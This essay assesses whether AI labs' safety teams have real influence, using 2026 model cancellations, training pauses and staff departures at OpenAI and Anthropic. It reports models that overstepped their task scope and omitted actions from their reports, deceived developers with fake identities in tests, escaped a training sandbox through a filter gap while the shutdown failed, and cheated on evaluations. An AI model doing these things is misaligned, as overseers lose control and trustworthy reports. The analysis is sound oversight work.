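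It would favour integration if, after a merger, safety staff got access to new models earlier and more of their suggestions changed how the company trains those models. Evidence for a separate reporting line would include releases that research managers wanted but an independent group stopped, or warnings that became milder as they passed up through the research organisation.

The number of formal objections is harder to interpret. If it falls after a merger, the staff may be fixing problems before anyone needs to object, or they may have stopped bothering. Comparing the number with what outside testers find helps show which is happening. If the testers also find fewer serious flaws in the company's new models, integration is probably working. If they find as many as before, objections are probably being lost before they reach senior management.

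## Check whether the authority has been used

A safety team's written power to stop a release is weak evidence that the team has real authority until someone uses that power. The strongest public evidence that a team isn't decorative is a decision in which the company gave up something significant because its safety staff objected. It is usually easier to find out what the company gave up than whether safety staff were the reason.

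### A form for judging a delay

The same five questions work for a delay, a cancellation or a restricted release.

| Question | Suggests real influence | Suggests little influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the problem? | Safety staff, before outsiders knew of it | A victim, a journalist or a regulator |
| What did the decision cost? | A finished product, a launch date or a large training run | Little, or only what the company would have lost anyway |
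| Did outside pressure come first? | No | Yes, within the previous few weeks |
| Did a rule require the decision? | Yes, and the company followed it at a high price | Yes, but the company argued that it didn't apply |
| Did the decision hold? | Until the company had fixed the problem | Until the news coverage faded |

A "no" to the fourth question is harder to interpret. If no rule required the decision, someone inside the company probably won an argument, which is a good sign. But the next executive is free to decide differently.

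"Unknown" is an acceptable answer, and often the only honest one to the first question, because companies tend to announce decisions without saying who argued for them. It also matters whether anyone wanted to go ahead. If everyone agreed that a model wasn't good enough, cancelling it reveals little about who wins when they disagree.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

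In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations. These tested whether the model stayed within the scope it had been given and whether it reported the actions it took. It tended to go beyond its task without checking back for directions, and it didn't always tell people what it had or hadn't done. These faults are worse together, because a user can't correct an agent's overstepping if the agent doesn't report it.

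Jain presented the decision as a trade-off in which a developer has to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A model that gives up at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps going may exceed a limit somebody set on purpose.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model it expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The news also came out the day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

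OpenAI lost less than the headlines suggested, though. It gave up an upgrade and some time, but GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. It also said it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it kept much of what it had invested.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation seems to have held. A stricter test is whether later models built on the same base do better in the two evaluations that Astra failed.

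The first and fourth questions are harder to answer. Jain's job and the kind of tests suggest that safety staff raised the problem, but it isn't clear who made the decision or whether anyone opposed it. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", so no regulator appears to have ordered it, though a written internal standard may have required it.

On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and some of these attacks involved inventing fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. The result still matters for how we read the cancellation, because if OpenAI only requires a new model to be no worse than the last one,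 each bad release lowers the standard for the next.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

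In a separate slowdown, OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It would therefore slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing down a model because of its hacking ability.

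Both delays were short. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, 27 days after the warning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and argued that what matters is whether labs take "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard. By that test, 27 days could be enough if the safeguards worked.

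There is some reason to doubt that they did. On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

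In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. So the staff had the authority to stop this run and a rule for when to use it, but they were about two hours late.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the training of the model that had escaped and planned to start over, which is a clearer sacrifice than a delay.

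Radar Digital (2026) reports in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* that this second pause ended on October 1 after 11 days, so it began on September 20, the day of the escape and five days before OpenAI announced it. The pause looked like a response to bad publicity because the announcement, on September 25, came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

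If those dates are right, an internal alert caused the pause before outsiders knew about the escape. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, and OpenAI may have stopped one run on September 20 and the rest later, so the dates are worth confirming. OpenAI had also been under pressure for two months by then.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It announced on October 23 that it had resumed after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened.

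### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and offered it only to approved organisations. In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

Of these cases, Mythos Preview is the best example of a company acting without outside pressure. Anthropic restricted the model about three months before the July incidents, so it wasn't reacting to them. It is less clear how much Anthropic lost by doing this. For about two months it gave up most of the customers for its strongest model, but it could still work with the approved organisations, and their interest was good publicity.

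It is unclear who raised the problem and whether Anthropic's own policy required the restriction. Penn's comment shows that a product executive supported caution by June, but she wasn't describing an objection from safety staff. If everyone at the company favoured the restriction, that would be a good sign about the company's priorities but only weak evidence of its safety team's power.

Anthropic also paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says the company disclosed the pause around the start of September. In mid-August, Anthropic had argued that a pause would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two statements may be compatible, since the pause could have come before that argument, but the order isn't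 clear.

Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That decision was less dramatic but may be better evidence, because it took people away from products months before the July incidents. Security is broader than AI safety, though, and the move may have had more to do with protecting the company from hackers.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Mythos Preview |
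|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who raised it** | Probably safety staff | An outside break-in, then OpenAI's tests of Astra | Internal monitoring | Unknown |
| **Cost** | A planned launch | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | About 11 days, and one model's training | Wider sales for about two months |
| **Outside pressure first** | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the escape was not yet public | No major incident |
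| **Rule required it** | Unclear | Yes for Astra, disputed for the rest | Yes for stopping the run, unclear for the wider pause | Unclear |
| **Held** | Apparently | Until OpenAI added safeguards, but another escape followed | Until OpenAI tightened security | Until a safer version was ready |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing from this table. Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause of this kind, which implies that these three had not announced one by early September. According to Axios, every major lab had reported recent cyber incidents by mid-August, so all three had occasions to consider a pause. We don't know whether their safety staff asked for one, so their absence from the table shouldn't count as a refusal.

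### The July dispute over OpenAI's framework

Overruled objections and ignored rules need the same scrutiny as delays. The clearest recent dispute began within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, when several AI safety experts argued that the company's own *Preparedness Framework* already required it to stop. In it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

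A model reaches that level if it can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The models in the break-in had found unknown flaws, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition.

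OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether it had. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is a reasonable way to find out what happened, but the framework was supposed to determine whether development could continue in the meantime.

The case against OpenAI is weaker than it first looks. Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at the Critical level, but noted that the definition covers flaws "of all severity levels". To reach that level, a model might have to show that it could take deep control of an operating system, which the break-in may not have done.

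When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, its evidence included an attack of that kind. In expert-led tests, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected system. OpenAI also said Astra was the first model it had classified as Critical, so it had not given the July model that classification. The rule can consistently be read to mean that Astra crossed the line and the July model did not.

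OpenAI's response was also close to what its critics wanted. Right after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused some training for two weeks. It later deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

The critics still have a point, because OpenAI paused without saying the rule required it to. So a safety researcher who wants to stop a similar model next year can't cite the July case as a precedent. The company also kept control over when the pause would end, since it hadn't accepted the framework's condition for resuming.

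It was the second such dispute that year. In February, critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not been shown to do so. Johnson pointed out in July that the models in the break-in had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were now.

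In February, OpenAI interpreted a vague rule in the way that let it carry on. One such choice proves little, because someone has to interpret vague rules and the company may have been right. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI settled every ambiguity in favour of speed. An observer can list the disputed rules and note how the company interpreted each one.

OpenAI may also have had chances to intervene before the break-in. Its investigation found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. Axios reported that during one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. If a safety researcher noticed this at the time and asked to halt the run, OpenAI's response would be better evidence of the safety team's influence than anything the company did after July.

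### Older disputes about GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, reports that in late 2022 he told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it. OpenAI's independent directors heard about this from an employee, not from Altman. When The New York Times reported on the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4. It later acknowledged using an early version and said the safety board had approved the tests afterwards.

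The stories matter because they concern the power a safety team needs. A review can't stop anything if it can happen after the test, or if a chief executive can say it's finished when it isn't. The stories also suggest that some directors took the approvals seriously, since Toner checked them.

These cases are less useful for judging OpenAI today. Toner later voted to remove Altman, so she is a party to the dispute, and the accounts don't establish whether he knew that what he said was wrong. Microsoft ran the Indian test, so that case is partly about Microsoft. OpenAI has since replaced much of its leadership and its release process. The cases are worth including as history, but they should count for much less than what the company did in 2026.

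### Decisions made after a scandal

Every OpenAI decision in the table came after the Hugging Face break-in became public. By August, US lawmakers had proposed a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and the European Union had new powers to inspect models, restrict access to its market and fine developers, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for help to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

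A sceptic could say that a company in this position would cancel a model even if it usually ignored its safety team, because another incident might ruin the company. On this view, the decision shows how worried the executives were but almost nothing about the team.

The sceptic is right that pressure weakens the evidence. In the invented example of a cancelled release, the likelihood ratio was 6 (0.30 / 0.05). After a scandal, a cancellation becomes more likely whether the team is understaffed or decorative. If the two probabilities rise to 0.60 and 0.30, the ratio falls to 2.

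But pressure alone doesn't explain which models OpenAI stopped. The pressure was intense throughout September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. We should expect these decisions if the test results mattered.

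"Decorative" describes a team's effect, so if a scandal makes executives listen to safety staff, the staff have real influence for as long as that lasts. But it may not last. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Nolan reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A similar decision in a quiet year, with a competitor about to launch, would be much stronger evidence than any of these.

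The same frightened leadership team decided on the August pause, the September pause and the cancellation within about ten weeks, so the three decisions aren't independent evidence. The September pause and the cancellation add something, especially if an internal alert caused the September pause, but much less than the August pause does.

### Marketing and technical trouble

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can be good advertising. People have suspected OpenAI of using this tactic since 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, then released it later that year. Jackson expected the same complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes such an announcement a risky way to impress them.

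The stated reason for a delay helps to judge whether the delay was marketing. Saying that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking is partly a boast, but it is hardly a selling point that a model oversteps its instructions and leaves things out of its reports, especially for a company that wants businesses to trust its agents. The marketing explanation therefore fits Mythos Preview and the August slowdown of Astra better than it fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

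Outside tests of the claimed danger also help. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos Preview had made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore more than publicity, though Anthropic may have enjoyed the attention.

Technical trouble is the bigger problem for GPT-6.1 Astra. A customer who asks an agent to tidy one database doesn't want it to delete another without telling them. A company with no interest in safety might cancel such a model simply because it was a bad product. Given this and the scandal, a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems more reasonable than 6.

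It would help to know how GPT-6.1 Astra did on ordinary measures of quality. If it beat its predecessor at the work customers pay for and OpenAI still cancelled it, safety was probably the deciding reason. If its gains were small, OpenAI had little to lose by cancelling it, and safety may not have been the deciding reason.

Delays that do a company little harm are common too. In July 2025, a week before launch, Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, to allow more safety tests. Aidan Clark, a research executive at OpenAI, pointed out that the company couldn't withdraw the model once people had downloaded it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released it in early August. A delay of a few weeks is a sensible precaution before an irreversible release, but a company with a decorative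 safety team might well have taken it too.

### Vetoes that nobody sees

Outsiders found out about several of these decisions late. Anthropic revealed its training pause weeks after it began, and OpenAI's September pause may have been under way for five days before the company mentioned it. Other labs have probably stopped runs or dropped models without telling anyone, and outsiders have almost no way to find out about a cancelled model that never had a public name or a launch date.

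The most effective safety teams may have the fewest vetoes to report, because they fix problems during training. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in early training and to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If safety staff were responsible for that improvement, their work months before launch did more for Astra's safety than an objection in the final week could have done.

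But OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and the UK institute's results suggest the opposite. Both results could be right, since they come from different tests, but the UK results don't support the idea that OpenAI fixed Astra's problems early.

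## Read departures for their cause

People leave understaffed safety teams, decorative ones and good ones, so an observer needs to know whether unusually many people left, and why. Publicity can make a single resignation look like a verdict on the team, because outsiders nearly always find out when a prominent researcher quits but rarely find out when a safety team stops a model. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his posts about it reached more than 100 million people overnight.

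### Is the number unusual?

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. If 15% would leave in an ordinary year, we would expect 4.5 departures (30 × 0.15), so 14 is about three times as many.

The binomial formula gives the chance of this happening by luck. If each of n people has the same probability p of leaving, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's, then the probability that exactly k of them leave is:

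P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With n = 30 and p = 0.15, the probabilities for k = 14 through 30 add up to about 0.00004, or 1 in 26,000.

That seems to rule out luck, but the 15% rate is only an illustration. Companies compete hard for AI researchers, so the normal rate could be much higher. At 30% a year, 14 or more people would leave about one time in 25.

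The assumption that people decide independently is even shakier. Colleagues share managers, hear the same bad news and talk to each other about quitting. Rosie Campbell said she left OpenAI partly because Miles Brundage had left and the team they had worked on no longer existed, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Suppose, for example, that the 30 people form ten groups of three, and that each group stays or leaves together.

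| Assumption | Expected departures | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 15% leave, each deciding alone | 4.5 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 25% leave, each deciding alone | 7.5 | 1 in 120 |
| 30% leave, each deciding alone | 9 | 1 in 25 |
| 15% leave, in ten groups of three | 4.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 15% leave, in six groups of five | 4.5 | 1 in 21 |

Real friendships are more complicated than this, but the table shows that the "1 in 26,000" figure mostly reflects an assumption. The count also became news because it was so high. A team that loses four people out of 30 rarely gets an article, and some team at an AI company will always have the highest departure rate in a given year.

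Fourteen departures are still good evidence that something happened to this group, though not of what it was.

### Compare with the rest of the company

The best comparison for a safety team's departures is with departures among other staff at the same company over the same period. An observer could list 30 safety staff and 100 other researchers from their professional profiles, then check a year later how many of each are still there. If 40% of each group has left, the company has a retention problem that isn't specific to its safety team.

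Safety staff can leave as part of a wider executive turnover, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and its chief futurist, who had once led a team on the company's mission, all left within a short time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists their exits alongside those of Fidji Simo, the company's second-in-command, who left after a medical leave; Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer; and Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer. One Axios source called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

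Listing only the safety leaders who left makes the departures look like an exodus from safety, but the full list looks more like a change of leadership before a share sale. A company could still use a general reshuffle to remove safety managers it found a nuisance. An observer could test for this by comparing the percentage of safety leaders who left with the percentage of other leaders who left.

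The same caution applies to xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* notes that half of the company's founding members had left by February 2026. The departure of Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, is less surprising given that cofounders in all kinds of roles were leaving.

### Four kinds of reason

What people say when they leave is usually more informative than how many leave. Most statements fit one of four kinds, or a mixture. The examples in the table are invented.

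| Kind of reason | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time or staff | "We had four days to test the model" | Understaffed, though a decorative team can be busy too |
| Refused resources | "We asked for chips and they said no" | Depends on whether the company could afford them |
| Overruled or ignored | "We reported the flaw and they shipped it anyway" | Decorative, if it kept happening |
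| Unrelated to the team's resources or influence | "I want to work nearer my family" | Neither |

The last kind includes some serious objections. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She may well have been right to worry about what advertising would do to the company, but her reason doesn't help us judge its safety team.

A departing employee's complaint that names a decision, who made it and when is more useful than a complaint about priorities, because a reporter can check it with other people.

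### Leike and Brundage in 2024

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI combines two of the four kinds. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes him as writing that his team had been "struggling for compute", which is a complaint about refused resources. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he also said he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". That is closer to being overruled, although these statements don't identify a particular decision.

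Later reporting supports the complaint about compute, so Leike's resignation adds little to an estimate that already includes the broken pledge.

Miles Brundage's departure in October 2024 is harder to classify. He led a team that advised OpenAI and the outside world on preparing for AGI. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage said the company had placed tighter and tighter limits on what he could publish, and that he thought people would take his warnings more seriously if they didn't come from industry. OpenAI had also narrowed his job over the years and was moving his economists under a new chief economist. Meyer speculates that this may have been the final straw.

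OpenAI replied that independent work would let Brundage have an impact "on a wider scale", and offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

Most of this belongs to the fourth kind, but Kokotajlo also complained about the limits on publication. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish about the risks of AGI. Every company controls what its employees publish, but if the communications department reviews a safety team's papers while the people who approve releases rarely see its findings, the team is probably there for the company's reputation.

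### Sharma, Heidecke and Coxon in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February. In his resignation letter, he worried about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he planned to study poetry. By "pressures", he may have meant a dispute in which someone overruled him, or how he felt about his life. Tech Brew includes no reply from Anthropic. Without more detail, the letter is very weak evidence about whether the safety team is understaffed or decorative.

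Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July as the company merged its safety and research teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his departure as the latest in a long line of safety exits. *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, thanked Heidecke and said research and safety would enter a new phase under Mia Glaese. Because this is the company's account of the reorganisation rather than Heidecke's account of why he left, his reason should be recorded as "unknown".

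IT之家 lists eight leaders who have left OpenAI's safety teams in recent years, and reports that the analyst Andrew Curran jokingly compared the pattern to a curse in *Harry Potter*. One person may leave a job for personal reasons, but if everyone who holds it leaves within a year or two, something is probably wrong with the job. The problem could still be either an impossible workload or a lack of influence.

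Coxon's departure got the most attention but has the least to do with a safety team. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so it would be a mistake to count him as a departure from Anthropic's safety staff. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but he didn't call it fake.

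Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he was afraid that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His first statement counts only slightly in favour of the company's safety staff, because he had been there for four months and worked on something else.

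Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger. He believed the company was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission is about the limits of the science, and it would be true even if Anthropic's safety team had all the staff and influence it wanted.

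### Scoring a mixed statement

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is the most useful of the 2026 cases because of his job. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his decision in an October essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

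Part of Robinson's complaint is about overload. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He also had a more basic objection to releasing systems and fixing them when something goes wrong, which he said guarantees periodic failures. And he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. That last point is partly about staffing, because it concerns who the company hires, but hiring more people of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

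To score a statement like this, split it into separate claims and estimate how likely a leaver would be to make each one under each explanation. The second estimate has to take the first claim as given. These numbers are illustrative:

| Claim | If understaffed | If decorative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| We were too busy to consider big changes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| The culture is broken, given the first claim | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
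| Both | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.33 |

An observer who started at 50% would end at 57% in favour of "understaffed", which is not much for such a widely read essay.

Even the direction is uncertain, because a decorative team can also be very busy, especially if it writes reports for one launch after another. If the 0.20 should be 0.30, the final figure drops to 47%.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week earlier, which gives that claim some support, but the company didn't address whether the people writing the safety reports had time to think.

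A reporter could learn more from Robinson by asking in how many of those 12 launches something in the safety report changed what the company did. Few people are better placed to answer. If he said eight, his complaint about sprinting would describe an understaffed team, but if he said zero, the sprinting was probably for show, whether or not he saw it that way.

### Where they went and who replaced them

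Where someone goes next can help explain a vague departure statement. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence. All three evidently still thought safety research was worth doing but preferred to do it elsewhere. They may have left because their team lacked influence, or because they had a better offer. Brundage wanted to work outside the industry. Sharma and Coxon planned to leave the field altogether, and people who do that may be tired of it or object to it.

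How the company fills the vacancy is better evidence, since it shows what the company wants. It matters how long the job stays empty, whether the successor has the same rank and powers, and whether they have the expertise for it. A fair comparison is how the same company fills its other vacancies.

By that standard, OpenAI replaced Heidecke quickly. It announced that Glaese would take charge of safety as part of a larger job, and by late September Saachi Jain was speaking for the company as head of safety systems. When Dresser left, OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, an executive from the security company Wiz. OpenAI found a successor in both cases, but its revenue chief got a direct replacement, while its most senior safety job became half of Glaese's role.

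Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, and her departure deserves more attention than it got. Anyone assessing the company should find out whether she still chaired the group when she left, and who chairs it now.

### What leavers can't say

A polite farewell may be sincere, or the leaver may be unable to risk saying anything else. Many employment contracts ban people from sharing confidential information, which covers most of what an outsider would like to know. Some companies also ask leavers to promise not to criticise them, in what is called a non-disparagement agreement. In 2024 Vox reported on OpenAI's restrictive agreements for departing staff, according to Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024*. It helps to find out whether a leaver signed such an agreement, and whether the company has since released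 people from it.

Shares can have the same effect without any contract. A former employee with a large stake in a company loses money if their criticism lowers its value. Criticism that costs the critic money is therefore more credible, and silence from someone with a stake is less reassuring.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a lot and had nothing to gain from praising the company. The OpenAI shares he still owned explain little of his criticism of Anthropic. They could in theory gain value from bad news about a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

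Critics can have other interests too. Robinson wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone, but he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. That suggests he and his advisers chose the wording carefully, though it doesn't make his account false.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The paper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

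A week later the three denied it in an open letter, writing that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The next day OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three had accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety.

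The timing of the dismissals looks bad for OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had described himself as OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluation group METR during its inquiry into the break-in. The dismissals became public two days after The New York Times reported that executives had brushed aside employees' warnings.

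But *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an early review of the coverage, found that nobody had established what the information was, who received it or whether it concerned a safety problem. The case would be strong evidence that the team lacked influence if the three passed on a warning that executives had ignored, but no evidence of that if they passed on trade secrets. Korbak had also posted in September that he was happy to be allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". This counts against the theory of a purge, since the company evidently tolerated some public criticism, at least until then.

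OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. In each case an outsider has two incompatible accounts and little way to choose between them, so it would be wrong to assume either that all six people were silenced critics or that the company's stated reasons are complete.

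The October dismissals may have made OpenAI staff more afraid to speak. If so, fewer complaints will reach the public even without any improvement inside the company. A winter without public complaints would therefore be weaker evidence of a contented safety team than it would have been a year earlier.

The researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others. Both have the standing to investigate. If either does so and publishes its findings, that would be a small but real sign of independence.

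### Would believers leave only if the work was futile?

Salib, a law professor, argues that resignations by safety researchers mean more than ordinary ones. In 2024 OpenAI offered them the best AI systems to study, talented colleagues, enormous resources and a good position from which to sound the alarm if a dangerous system appeared. A researcher who thought AI might kill everyone would, by leaving, give up perhaps their best chance to prevent it. Salib concludes that such a researcher would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

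He also considers a less alarming explanation, that safety research had become unnecessary and its leaders were clinging to an obsolete division. He rejects it on the persuasive grounds that Leike and Sutskever were skilled enough to have moved easily to prestigious jobs making models more capable.

The weak point is the word "only". Leike joined Anthropic, so leaving made sense if he believed he would achieve more there. A researcher whose findings change one decision a year might sensibly leave for a company where they would change three, even though the first company's team has some influence.

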